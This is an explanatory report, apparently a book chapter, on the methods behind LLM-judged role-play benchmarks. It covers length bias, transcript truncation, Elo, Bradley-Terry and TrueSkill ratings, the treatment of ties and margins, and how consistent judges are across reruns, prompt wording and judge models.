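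In RP-Bench, models with longer replies tend to receive higher scores from the judge. Grok 4.1 averages 137 words per reply and Claude Opus 4.6 averages 534. Across the 20 models, average reply length has a rank correlation of about 0.46 with the judge's scores on the 1–5 scale. Its correlation with the ranking from human voters, who compared full 12-turn dialogues, is higher, at about 0.60. The judge and the voters may both favor longer replies, or the better models may simply write more. Mistral's model is an exception to the pattern, with the second-longest replies but only 15th place in the judge's ranking. A correlation between length and score can't show on its own that a judge is biased. Testing for bias would require varying the length while holding quality constant, which is hard to do with a conversation.

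EQ-Bench 3 truncates long outputs before a pairwise comparison. Suppose a benchmark cut every reply at 300 words. A typical Opus reply would lose 44% of its text but would still be more than twice as long as a typical Grok reply, which would lose nothing. Making them equal would require a limit of 137 words, which would remove about three quarters of the Opus reply. Truncation therefore limits how much a model can gain from writing very long replies, but it doesn't change differences in length below the limit.

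Truncating a transcript can also remove the most important part. In EQ-Bench 3's role-play scenarios, a model writes its analysis of everyone's feelings before its reply, so a cut at the end could leave the judge with all of the analysis but only half of the message to the upset person. A reply that stops mid-sentence may also look careless, even though the model finished it properly. EQ-Bench usually leaves transcripts whole for rubric scoring to preserve detail, so its two rankings can be based on different text from the same model.

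The choice of what to cut matters more in long conversations. Trimming each reply keeps every turn but loses the endings, where a model often asks a question or suggests getting help. Cutting off the end of the transcript loses the later turns, and models' behavior changes over a conversation. Gong and colleagues describe a warm-up effect, with lower empathy scores in the first two turns than in later ones. In the delusion audit described earlier, a judge that saw only the opening turns would have compared GPT-4o when it was near its best at referring the user to help with GPT-5 before it had improved.

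*RankJudge* (2026) tests judges on pairs of multi-turn conversations in which the worse one has exactly one bad reply. The fault may be an evasion, an unnecessary refusal or a failure to ask for clarification, with no factual error. If truncation removed that reply, the judge would have to choose between two sound conversations.

Human voters on RP-Bench also ranked models differently depending on whether they compared single replies or full dialogues. The two groups' rankings had a correlation of −0.13. The paper's claim that the ranking "inverts" is too strong for a correlation so close to zero, especially with only eleven models in both rankings. But there is no sign that a good single reply predicts a good twelve-turn performance, so a benchmark that shortens its transcripts may measure a different skill.

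Other methods leave the transcripts whole. ESC-Judge caps each message at 512 tokens (word fragments) when it is generated, so the judge at least reads the same text as the simulated user did. PingPong subtracts a penalty for long replies after the judging. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a statistical correction for a leaderboard based on human votes. Its ranking model estimates how much differences in length, formatting and loading time contribute to a win, and credits the models only with the remainder. If better models write longer replies because they include more useful content, this correction takes away some of the credit they deserve.

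## How pairwise verdicts become Elo-style ratings

A pairwise pass gives a benchmark hundreds or thousands of verdicts about which of two transcripts is better, but a leaderboard needs one number per model. Counting wins would place a model far too high if it had faced only weak opponents. Comparing every model with the same opponent avoids this, but if that opponent is much weaker than the models being compared, they all win nearly every time and the results barely separate them.

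AI leaderboards borrowed their rating method from chess federations, which had solved a similar problem decades earlier. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) launched the best-known example, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. LMSYS, a research group, wanted a system that could rank all the models in a single order without comparing every pair, and place a new model after relatively few comparisons. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, add that it is hard to get thousands of visitors to follow one grading scale, while anyone can say which of two answers is better. Role-play benchmarks have only a few judges to keep consistent, but pairwise comparisons can still help them separate models whose rubric scores are close together.

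### Elo's formula and one upset

The Elo system, which the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960, gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. To derive the formula, give each model a positive strength s, and suppose that A's odds of beating B are s_A to s_B. If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, A should win three times out of four. In general, A's chance of winning is

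s_A / (s_A + s_B) = 1 / (1 + s_B/s_A)

Elo ratings put strength on a logarithmic scale, with R = 400 log₁₀ s. The ratio s_B/s_A then becomes 10^((R_B − R_A)/400), and A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Only the difference between the ratings matters. The number 400 is a convention that makes a 400-point lead equal to odds of ten to one.

| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
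| 0 | 50% |
| 25 | 53.6% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

An expected score equals the chance of winning only when there are no draws. In chess, a draw counts as half a point, so a player with an expected score of 64% might win 50% of games, draw 28% and lose 22%.

After each match, the system compares the actual score S_A (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss) with the expected one and moves the rating by a fraction of the difference:

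new R_A = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

The step size K sets how far one result can move a rating. Suppose a model rated 1200 loses to one rated 1000, with K at 32. The higher-rated model's expected score is 0.76 and its actual score is 0, so it loses 32 × 0.76 = 24.3 points and drops to 1175.7. The winner gains the same amount and rises to 1024.3. If the higher-rated model had won, each rating would have moved by only 7.7 points. Chatbot Arena used a K of 4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), and with that value the upset would have moved each rating by 3 points.

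### Why the order of matches matters

Suppose models A and B both start at 1000 and are compared three times, with K = 32. If A wins twice and B wins once, the final ratings depend on when B wins.

| A's results in order | A's rating | B's rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, win, loss | 1011.7 | 988.3 | 23.5 |
| Win, loss, win | 1014.7 | 985.3 | 29.3 |
| Loss, win, win | 1017.3 | 982.7 | 34.7 |

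The gap is almost 50% larger when A's loss comes first than when it comes late. A is already the favourite when it loses late, so it loses more points. An early loss also makes A's later wins count as mild upsets.

Letting the order of games affect ratings is useful in chess, because a player who lost in January and has won ever since has probably improved. But a language model with fixed weights doesn't improve during a benchmark. "AI models don't change between releases," says Roland Daynauth, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). A benchmark can also run hundreds of comparisons at once, so their order may reflect only which requests the judge's server finished first.

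One remedy is to shuffle the matches many times and average the resulting ratings, as *Elo Uncovered* (2023) does with a series of 1,000 results between two models. A simpler remedy is to fit all the results at once instead of updating the ratings after each match.

### Fitting every result at once

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, uses the same curve as Elo but treats each strength as a fixed unknown. Write θ_i for the strength of model i on a natural-log scale. The probability that i beats j is

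p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

If i beat j on w_ij occasions, the probability of the whole set of results, called the likelihood, is proportional to

L(θ) = ∏ (over pairs i < j) p_ij^(w_ij) · p_ji^(w_ji)

The software finds the strengths that maximize L. L depends only on the win counts, so the order of the matches doesn't affect the estimated strengths.

For A's two wins and one loss, L is p²(1 − p), which is largest when p is 2/3. The best-fitting difference in strength is therefore ln 2, or 0.693. To put strengths on the familiar scale, Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, use the standard conversion

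R_i = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) θ_i

The factor 400/ln 10 is about 173.7, so A leads by 120 points whichever match it lost. The Elo gaps were much smaller because both models started with equal ratings and three small updates changed them only slightly. Still, 120 isn't a trustworthy estimate, since the best-fitting gap would have been infinite if A had won all three matches. Kargi and Salinas avoid infinite gaps by adding a small penalty for extreme strengths.

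The fit can predict results for two models that were never compared directly. Suppose A and C have each been compared only with B. A beat B in 7 of 10 comparisons, and B beat C in 6 of 10, so A's odds against B are 7 to 3 and B's odds against C are 6 to 4. Multiplying them gives A odds of 3.5 to 1 against C, so the fit predicts that A would beat C 78% of the time and rates A 218 points higher.

Now suppose A and C do meet, and A wins only 6 of 10. No set of three strengths can match all three results exactly, so the fitted strengths can only approximate them.

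| Pair | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 63% | 96 |
| A against C | 60% | 67% | 120 |
| B against C | 60% | 53% | 24 |

With the average set to 1500, the ratings are 1572 for A, 1476 for B and 1452 for C. The new comparisons between A and C also narrowed the gap between A and B from 147 points to 96, although A and B had no further comparisons.

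The same arithmetic can be used to rate a new model. Suppose it wins 6 of 10 comparisons with a model rated 1200 and 3 of 10 with a model rated 1400, and the benchmark keeps those two ratings fixed. The new model's rating would be 1270 based on the first set of results alone, 1253 based on the second, and 1262 based on both. Twenty comparisons are enough to place it roughly on the leaderboard, even among forty other models.

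Chatbot Arena switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry in December 2023. Chiang and colleagues explain that Bradley-Terry is better suited to statistical estimation. Chatbot Arena's leaderboard of 28 October 2026 still used Bradley-Terry, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

The switch to Bradley-Terry wasn't an improvement on every measure, though. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared several rating systems on 244,978 Chatbot Arena match-ups between 57 models. When one model usually beat a second and the second usually beat a third, Bradley-Terry kept the three in that order 77% of the time and Elo 68%. But when both were fitted on three quarters of the data, Elo predicted the rest better, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.90 against 0.82.

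They attribute this to uneven match-ups. Some models had 954 comparisons and others more than 30,000, and Bradley-Terry overestimated GPT-4 Turbo, which had won about three quarters of its matches. On a smaller dataset where every model had roughly the same number of comparisons, all the rating systems predicted about equally well. EQ-Bench 3 is closer to the uneven case because it compares each new model mainly with opponents near its own level. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software that now runs the Chatbot Arena rankings, reweights the data to treat models with few comparisons fairly.

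### TrueSkill's mean and uncertainty

An Elo rating doesn't show whether it is based on five matches or five thousand. TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers designed in 2006 to match players on Xbox Live, keeps two numbers for each player: a mean μ, which is the best guess at the player's skill, and an uncertainty σ, which shrinks as results come in.

In TrueSkill, a player's performance varies from match to match around the player's true skill, with a standard deviation of β. The probability that A beats B therefore depends on both players' uncertainty as well as the gap between their means. If there are no draws,

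P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / c), where c² = 2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% when the two means are equal. A large σ pulls the prediction towards 50%, because a gap between the means is weaker evidence when the ratings are uncertain.

When A beats B, A's mean rises by (σ_A²/c)·v and B's falls by (σ_B²/c)·v. The factor v is larger for more surprising results and is 0.80 when the means are equal. Each player's step is proportional to the square of its uncertainty, so TrueSkill in effect uses a separate K for every player in every match.

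Suppose a new model with a mean of 1200 and an uncertainty of 200 beats an established model with the same mean but an uncertainty of 20, and β is 100. The new model's mean rises by 130 points to 1330, and its uncertainty falls to 152. The established model's mean falls by about one point. Under Elo with K at 32, both ratings would have moved by 16 points, even though the new model's rating was much less certain.

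Glicko, a chess rating system from 1995, takes a similar approach and calls the uncertainty a rating deviation. Its successor, Glicko-2, also tracks volatility, meaning how erratic a player's results are. Volatility is useful for rating a chess player who has a bad year, but less useful for a model with fixed weights, whose ability shouldn't change.

### What a tie does to a rating

Elo counts a tie as half a win. If our models rated 1200 and 1000 tie, the favourite scores 0.5 against an expected 0.76, so it loses 8.3 points at K = 32. The basic form of Bradley-Terry doesn't allow for ties, so leaderboards usually count each one as half a win for each model. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a leaderboard where researchers vote between answers to scientific questions, gets the same effect with whole numbers. It duplicates every vote, then counts half of the tied votes as wins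 for each model.

How a benchmark handles the judge's reversed verdicts can change a rating a great deal. In the earlier example of 168 judged pairs, A leads by 42 points if the benchmark counts them as half-wins, and by 120 if it discards them.

Statisticians have also extended Bradley-Terry so that a tie has its own probability. In Davidson's version from 1970, which *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) uses, the chances of a win, a loss and a draw for i against j are in the proportions

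e^θ_i : e^θ_j : e^(η + (θ_i + θ_j)/2)

The number η sets how common draws are in general. If η is 0 and two models are equally strong, a win, a draw and a loss each have a probability of one third. If η is still 0 but one model is rated 400 points higher, it wins 71% of the time, draws 22% and loses 7%. When many models share one η, two models that tie unusually often get similar ratings.

These models are a doubtful fit for a judge that reverses itself in 64% of pairs. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that statisticians developed them for cases in which ties are a minority of results and occur between nearly equal players. A reversed verdict may only show that the judge favors whatever it reads first.

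Even a sincere tie may not mean that two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, suspected that people often vote for a draw because the question was easy and both models got it right. They replayed three sets of human votes from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots in their original order. Before each vote, a rating system predicted a win, a loss or a draw from the ratings so far. In one run, draws changed the ratings as usual. In the other, draws left the ratings unchanged, but the system still had to predict them.

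The table below shows accuracy on two of the three datasets, which cover search tools and models that interpret images. The last column shows the average relative gain over all three.

| System | Search, draws used | Search, draws ignored | Images, draws used | Images, draws ignored | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.94% | 45.03% | 42.80% | 45.07% | 3.0% |
| Glicko-2 | 46.95% | 47.91% | 46.88% | 47.03% | 0.7% |
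| Online Bradley-Terry | 46.28% | 47.29% | 46.96% | 47.46% | 1.1% |
| TrueSkill | 46.86% | 46.90% | 47.17% | 47.45% | 0.5% |

Online Bradley-Terry updates the strengths after each vote instead of fitting all the votes together. Ignoring draws helped all four systems, even though 30–40% of the votes were draws. Ignoring the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the benefit didn't come simply from making fewer updates.

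The gains are small, usually about one percentage point or less. To study what draws mean, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. They had almost no connection with how close the two models' ratings were, except that they were slightly rarer among the most mismatched pairs.

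Tang and colleagues' comparison of rating systems also conflicts with the Michigan result. Daynauth and colleagues found that Elo predicted best, but here it trailed the other three systems by a median of 3.6 percentage points, while those three were about level. The two studies set different prediction tasks, and Tang and colleagues included draws. Neither study is good evidence that one system is best everywhere.

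It isn't clear that a role-play benchmark should ignore ties too. Role-play is highly subjective, and the most subjective questions in this study produced fewer draws than average. The voters were also people who could choose a draw, whereas a model judge's tie is often a reversed verdict. Still, a role-play scenario can also be too easy. If two models both comfort a grieving user competently, a tie is better evidence that the scenario was easy than that the models would perform equally well in a harder one.

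### How margins of victory enter

Standard Elo ignores the margin of victory, so a narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one. In a judged benchmark this discards information, because the judge often reports how much better one transcript was.

Kargi and Salinas measured the loss this causes. They had eight judge models each compare about 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, covering 55 models. Each judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, once in each order, and the average difference was the margin. They then fitted Bradley-Terry in the usual way, counting each pair as a win, a loss or a tie, and compared the ratings with those from human votes.

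The judges mostly ranked the models in the right order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, but they misjudged the gaps between models by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge. They overrated strong models and underrated weak ones. If a real gap of 100 points stretches to 150, for instance, the stronger model's predicted win rate rises from 64% to 70%.

Kargi and Salinas attribute the stretched rating gaps to discarding the margin of each verdict. If one model is always slightly better than another, a judge may prefer it nine times out of ten by a small margin, while human voters split six to four. Counting only wins and losses then produces a much larger rating gap from the judge's verdicts than from the human votes.

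Their solution replaces each win or loss with a probability that depends on the margin m:

target = 1 / (1 + e^−βm)

This β, which is a different quantity from TrueSkill's, sets how quickly confidence rises with the margin. If β were 0.5, a margin of one point would count as 0.62 of a win and a margin of six points as 0.95. The rest of the Bradley-Terry fit stays the same. With β fitted to the data, the average error fell to 17.9 points. The data came from single requests to a chatbot, not role-play conversations, but the argument applies wherever a judge's margins reflect how close a comparison was.

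EQ-Bench 3 uses margins too. Standard TrueSkill accepts only a win, a loss or a draw, so a benchmark that uses it has to convert the margins. It could enter a large win as several wins. This moves the ratings further after a clear result, as it should, but it also reduces their uncertainty as if the judge had read several separate pairs of transcripts.

### What a single rating assumes

All these systems give each model a single rating. If a model played a lighthouse keeper well but handled a workplace dispute badly, its rating would combine the two. Adding ten more workplace scenarios to the benchmark would then lower the rating, even though the model hadn't changed.

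The formulas also treat results as independent once the models' strengths are known. Role-play benchmarks break this assumption when they reuse a transcript in several comparisons, as EQ-Bench 3 does. If a new model happened to write an unusually good reply in one scenario, it might beat five opponents there, and the system would count that one reply as five independent wins. Running the scenario again would give better evidence than adding a sixth opponent. The ranking may still be correct, but the stated uncertainty will be too small.

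A single rating scale also can't represent rock-paper-scissors cycles. If model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 7 of 10 comparisons, Bradley-Terry gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, far from the observed 70%. The leaderboard would show a three-way tie even though the models are easy to tell apart.

### Reading a 25-point lead

On 24 October 2026, the top two models on EQ-Bench 4 had ratings of 1364.9 and 1339.5. On the standard Elo scale, this 25.4-point lead gives the first model an expected score of 53.6%, or about 54 wins in 100 comparisons without ties. That is a small advantage, even before allowing for error in the ratings.

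The calculation is correct only if a 400-point gap on EQ-Bench's scale means odds of ten to one. There is some reason to doubt this, partly because the EQ-Bench website describes the EQ-Bench 3 scores as Bradley-Terry ratings, while the code repository describes them as TrueSkill ratings.

The repository is the better evidence because it contains the software that calculates the ratings. It includes a TrueSkill solver, and the script for adding a model to the official results recalculates the ratings. The repository's sample output lists a sigma for each model. Mistral Medium 3 has a rating of 1273, a sigma of 18.1 and a 95% range of 1237 to 1308, which is the rating plus or minus 1.96 sigmas. So EQ-Bench 3 uses TrueSkill, and the website's description is probably out of date or a loose name for ratings from pairwise comparisons.

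With TrueSkill, the expected win rate for a 25-point lead depends on β. If both models' uncertainties are small, a β of about 196 gives nearly the same prediction as Elo for closely rated opponents. With a β of 100, the same lead would give an expected win rate of 57%.

EQ-Bench 3 also reports a raw and a normalised rating. Adding the same number to every rating would leave the gaps between models unchanged, but multiplying the ratings would change the expected score that a given gap implies. If normalising doubled the gaps, a published lead of 25.4 would correspond to a raw lead of 12.7 and an expected score of 51.8%. If it halved them, the raw lead would be 50.8 and the expected score 57.3%. The two ratings are identical in the sample output, but that run compared only two models and left out the official leaderboard, so it doesn't show what normalising does to the published numbers.

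The 54% for EQ-Bench 4 is therefore a reasonable first guess, but the actual win rate may differ. The share of comparisons the leader won against the runner-up would be easier to interpret, provided the two had been compared often enough.

The ratings are meaningful only within their own leaderboard, because the starting point is arbitrary. xAI reported a rating of 1586 for Grok 4.1 Thinking on Paech's EQ-Bench 3, which is 221 points above the leader of EQ-Bench 4 a year later. The two benchmarks use different scenarios, judges and opponents, so this gap doesn't show which model is better.

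## How repeatable a judge's verdicts are

The rating formulas treat every verdict as a fixed result, but some verdicts would change if the benchmark ran again. Suppose a model scores 78 out of 100 one week and 75 the next. The judge may have scored the same transcripts differently, the simulated user may have said different things, or someone may have edited the judge's instructions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change one factor at a time.

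| What changes | What stays the same | What the spread in scores measures |
|---|---|---|
| Only the judge call | Transcript, judge, prompt | The judge's own randomness |
| Wording of the judge's prompt | Transcript, judge | Sensitivity to instructions |
| The judge | Transcript, prompt | Disagreement between judges |
| The conversation | Scenario, tested model, judge | Luck in how the conversation went |
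| The set of scenarios | Tested model, judge | Luck in which scenarios the designers chose |

Each new conversation needs a new judge call, so the spread in scores across conversations also includes the judge's randomness. Researchers have to measure that randomness separately before they can subtract it.

### More conversations or more judging

*CyclicJudge* (2026) treats each score as the sum of five parts: the model's true average, the effects of the scenario and of the particular conversation, the judge's bias, and leftover noise. Averaging shrinks these parts at different rates.

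Take a benchmark with 45 scenarios and one conversation in each. Say that conversations differ by 10 points (one standard deviation), and that repeated judge calls on one transcript differ by 5. The standard error, which is the typical error in the model's average score, is

√((10² + 5²) / 45) = 1.67

Judging every transcript five times divides only the judge's part by five:

√((10² + 5²/5) / 45) = 1.53

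Doubling the number of conversations divides everything by two:

√((10² + 5²) / 90) = 1.18

The repeated judging takes 225 judge calls. The larger benchmark takes 90, but it also needs 45 more conversations. Even a judge with no randomness would reduce the error on the original 45 conversations only to 1.49.

The 1.18 figure assumes that the extra conversations come from new scenarios. If the 10-point spread combines 8 points from differences between scenarios and 6 from chance variation within them (8² + 6² = 10²), then running the same 45 scenarios twice gives a standard error of 1.45. Scenario differences matter less when two models are compared on the same scenarios, because a scenario that is hard for both doesn't affect the gap between them.

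Neither remedy reduces the judge's bias. If a judge scores one model three points too high on every transcript, the average over a million conversations is still three points too high.

### Four ways to measure agreement

The simplest statistic is exact agreement, the share of transcripts that get the same verdict twice. It doesn't correct for chance agreement, so a judge that passes nearly every transcript will nearly always agree with itself, even if its verdicts on the few difficult ones are inconsistent.

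Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose a judge reads 100 transcripts twice and passes 95 each time, with 91 passing both times and one failing both times. Exact agreement is 92%. Chance would give 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16. Kappa doesn't reflect how rarely the verdict changed, and it can be very low whenever most scores are at the top of the scale. This happened in *ES-MemEval* (2026), a benchmark of emotional-support conversations. For one tested model, judge and human scores matched exactly on 86.7% of dialogues, but kappa was 0.19, mainly because the human scores were nearly all high.

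Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two runs and missing scores, and it can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. It doesn't show where the disagreement lies, so a judge whose scores vary only on close calls can get the same alpha as one whose scores vary a little on everything.

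The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between transcripts. With the numbers above, it is 10² / (10² + 5²), or 0.80. It is a poor measure of a judge's error because it also depends on how much the transcripts in the sample differ. If their real differences had a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same judge with the same error would get 0.50.

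### The same judge on the same text

Benchmark designers often set the judge's temperature to zero so that it always chooses the most likely next word. In theory, its verdicts should then be identical across runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested this by running four judges ten times each on standard sets of chatbot answers. Verdicts changed between runs at rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5% overall and about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once.

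The likely cause is that providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards can differ. Ayyagari suspects this mechanism but didn't isolate it.

The changed verdicts mostly cancelled out in Gemini's ranking of ten models, where the top groups stayed the same in all ten runs. The Sonnet judges' top three or top five, however, changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs. Even with Gemini, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to distinguish from zero. Ayyagari attributes that mainly to the limited number of prompts, so a perfectly repeatable judge would have had the same problem.

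Smaller and older judges have been less consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and the preference flipped 13.6% of the time on average and 56% of the time on one question. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three judges on MT-Bench gave the same judgement in all three runs 61.3% of the time, with an alpha of 0.563.

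*MTMCS-Bench* (2026) is closer to role-play in form because it tests safety in multi-turn dialogues that include images. Its judge scored the same outputs three times, and the results for most models changed little. This suggests that the averages are repeatable, but individual verdicts could still have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

There is hardly any data on how often a typical role-play judge would change its score on a second reading of the same text. EQ-Bench warns that results from *Judgemark*, its early test of how well models judge creative writing, "will vary somewhat between runs", but doesn't say by how much. *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) had 20 models judge replies to people's personal dilemmas, but it repeated each comparison only with the order of the replies swapped, so its results mix position bias with randomness.

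### Rewording the instructions

In Yagubyan's experiment, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RuVerBench, a larger study but one further from role-play.

RuVerBench has 2,458 items, each pairing one AI output with one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. The outputs are research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and logs of coding sessions, which average 49,400. Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers then settled the disagreements. A judge's score is the average of its accuracy on items where the output meets the criterion and its accuracy on items where it doesn't, so random guessing scores 50. The best scores were 94.7 on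 reports and 89.4 on coding.

Peng and colleagues then changed the procedure for six judges on a fifth of the items. They told the judges either to accept only explicit and complete evidence (the strict prompt) or to accept equivalent wording (the flexible prompt). They also tried taking the majority of several votes by the same judge.

| Change | Effect on reports (points) | Effect on coding logs (points) |
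|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | −4.0 to +1.0 | −9.2 to +11.8 |
| Flexible prompt | −2.5 to +2.4 | −8.1 to +1.8 |
| Majority of three votes | −0.2 to +0.9 | +0.4 to +3.3 |
| Majority of nine votes | +0.3 to +0.9 | −3.6 to +4.0 |

The same strict prompt that raised Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points on coding lowered Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. Repeated runs with an unchanged prompt had standard deviations of only 0.25 to 1.08 points, so randomness in the calls can't explain such large shifts. Their exact sizes are less certain, because they were measured on a fifth of the coding items, only about 170. The two prompts differed in the standard they set as well as in wording, so this is a harsher test than a paraphrase.

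Asking about several criteria in one call caused the largest drops. With five coding criteria per call, Kimi K2.6 lost 19.7 points and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4. On the shorter research reports, no judge lost more than two points with four criteria per call. A role-play transcript of a dozen turns is usually closer in length to the reports, so a judge that scores eight criteria at once may lose less than the coding results suggest. But Peng and colleagues removed every criterion that called for subjective preference, which would have excluded "entertaining" and "shows empathy".

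Voting helps when the judge is usually right. If the chance of a correct verdict on one call is p, the chance that a majority of three is correct is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a judge's votes on an item are independent and each is correct with probability 0.8, the majority of three votes is correct with probability 0.90, and the majority of nine with probability 0.98. If each vote is correct with probability 0.4, those probabilities are 0.35 and 0.27. Taking more votes therefore makes the majority verdict more likely to be wrong on items the judge usually gets wrong.

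This explains why GPT-OSS-120B did worse on coding with nine votes. It was usually right on 80.2% of the items, and seven votes brought its accuracy on those to 99.6%. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven and zero with nine. The zero was inevitable because Peng and colleagues sorted the items using the same nine runs, but the decline up to seven votes shows that extra votes lower accuracy on items the model usually gets wrong. They suggest three to five votes as a starting point.

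A change of rubric can also reorder models in conversations much closer to role-play. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested emotional-support chatbots by having one model play people in distress and another judge the transcripts on 19 metrics, such as whether the chatbot recognises a crisis. On the ordinary 1-to-10 scale, GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 8.79 to 8.63. When the same judge rescored the same transcripts by answering five yes-or-no questions per metric, Opus led by 7.63 to 6.95.

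### Replacing the judge

Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested *PersonaForge*, a system for training AI assistants on conversations with simulated users who reveal what they want bit by bit. They ran one model on 138 work tasks, three times before the training and three times after. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged all 828 conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored them again with the same prompts and rubrics.

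The two judges' scores correlated at 0.84. DeepSeek's scores showed an average gain of 15.7 points from the training, and Gemini's showed 15.6. Their estimates of the gain on individual tasks agreed less closely, correlating at 0.70, but the differences evidently cancelled out over the whole set.

This is good evidence that the improvement didn't depend on one judge, but it doesn't show whether the two judges would rank ten similar models in the same order, because it covers only one large difference between two versions of a model. Both judges also had a reference solution for every task, which isn't possible in role-play and should bring their scores closer together.

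In EMPATH, a second judge from a different company came within one point of the first on 93% of scores. It was stricter with all three models but ranked them in the same order. This agreement was fairly easy to reach, because most scores were between 8 and 10 and three models can be ranked in only six ways.

With more models, the choice of judge matters more. Ayyagari found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Sonnet judges put between 18% and 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, though truncated answers affected those figures. Kargi and Salinas report that on the public Arena-Hard leaderboard, one version of Gemini 2.5 won 79.0% of its comparisons with one judge and 49.1% with another, which moved it from second place to eighth. The published margins of error, 2 and 2.5 points, accounted for the number of prompts but not for the choice of judge, which had a far larger effect.

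### Repeating the conversation

Chacón Sartori also ran the whole benchmark five times with the same characters and scenarios but fresh conversations. On the typical metric, Claude Opus 4.7 had the steadiest scores, with a standard deviation of 0.43 points, but its score for giving crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10. GPT-5.5 looked weak at recognising a crisis in the original run, where it scored 6, but it averaged 9.4 over the five new runs.

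In one scenario, an older man mentions that his father beat him as a child and then changes the subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro played the scenario ten times, and its scores for whether it left the disclosure alone ranged from 3 to 9. In three runs it scored 5 or less because it brought the abuse up again uninvited. A benchmark that ran the scenario only once could have rated the model as either tactful or harmful.

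If the 19 metrics vary independently by each model's typical spread, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus has a standard error of about 0.17 points. The original gap was 0.16, so it is almost no evidence of which model is better.

EMPATH's reruns can't separate the judge's randomness from the conversation's, since the judge scored each new transcript only once. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) separated the two for voice assistants that handle simulated calls to airlines and company help desks. On the metrics scored by a judge, differences between conversations in the same scenario accounted for 40% to 80% of the variance, judge randomness for 5.5% to 37.5%, and differences between scenarios for 0% to 47%. The worked example above, where judge calls account for 20% of the variance, is within the range for judge randomness.

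Some of the variation between conversations comes from the simulated user rather than the tested model. Bogavelli and colleagues had to regenerate 12% of their calls because the simulated caller made an error, usually by straying from its instructions. In a role-play benchmark without such a check, those errors would raise or lower the tested model's score.

Results from two benchmarks of other tasks also point to rejudging as the smaller source of variation. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) scores records of AI agents' research work. On eight of its ten dimensions, a second run by the same agent changed the score more than rejudging the old record did. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses three judges together and recommends spending any extra money on new answers instead of more judging. All this evidence supports running more conversations first, but repeated judging can help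 more if the judge is noisy. If judge calls in the worked example varied by 20 points instead of 5, judging each transcript five times would cut the standard error from 3.33 to 2.00, a larger reduction than doubling the number of conversations would give.

### When the judge changes between releases

A leaderboard may add models for years, but its judge may not stay available that long. Most benchmarks access their judge through a company's paid API, so the company decides which version they use. It can withdraw an old model or, as Kargi and Salinas warn, update one without notice. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study.

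Even checking a judge's version can be difficult. When Chacón Sartori ran EMPATH in June 2026, OpenAI's interface returned a version name that included a date. Anthropic's and DeepSeek's returned only the name used in the request, so a reader can't confirm from the records that a later run used the same judge. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of an open-weight judge, but it may be weaker than the best closed ones.

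Some judges are harsher than others, so changing the judge can make a better model look worse. For example, if one model scored 80 in January and a new model scored 77 in June under a judge that scores five points lower, the new model would have scored 82 under the January judge.

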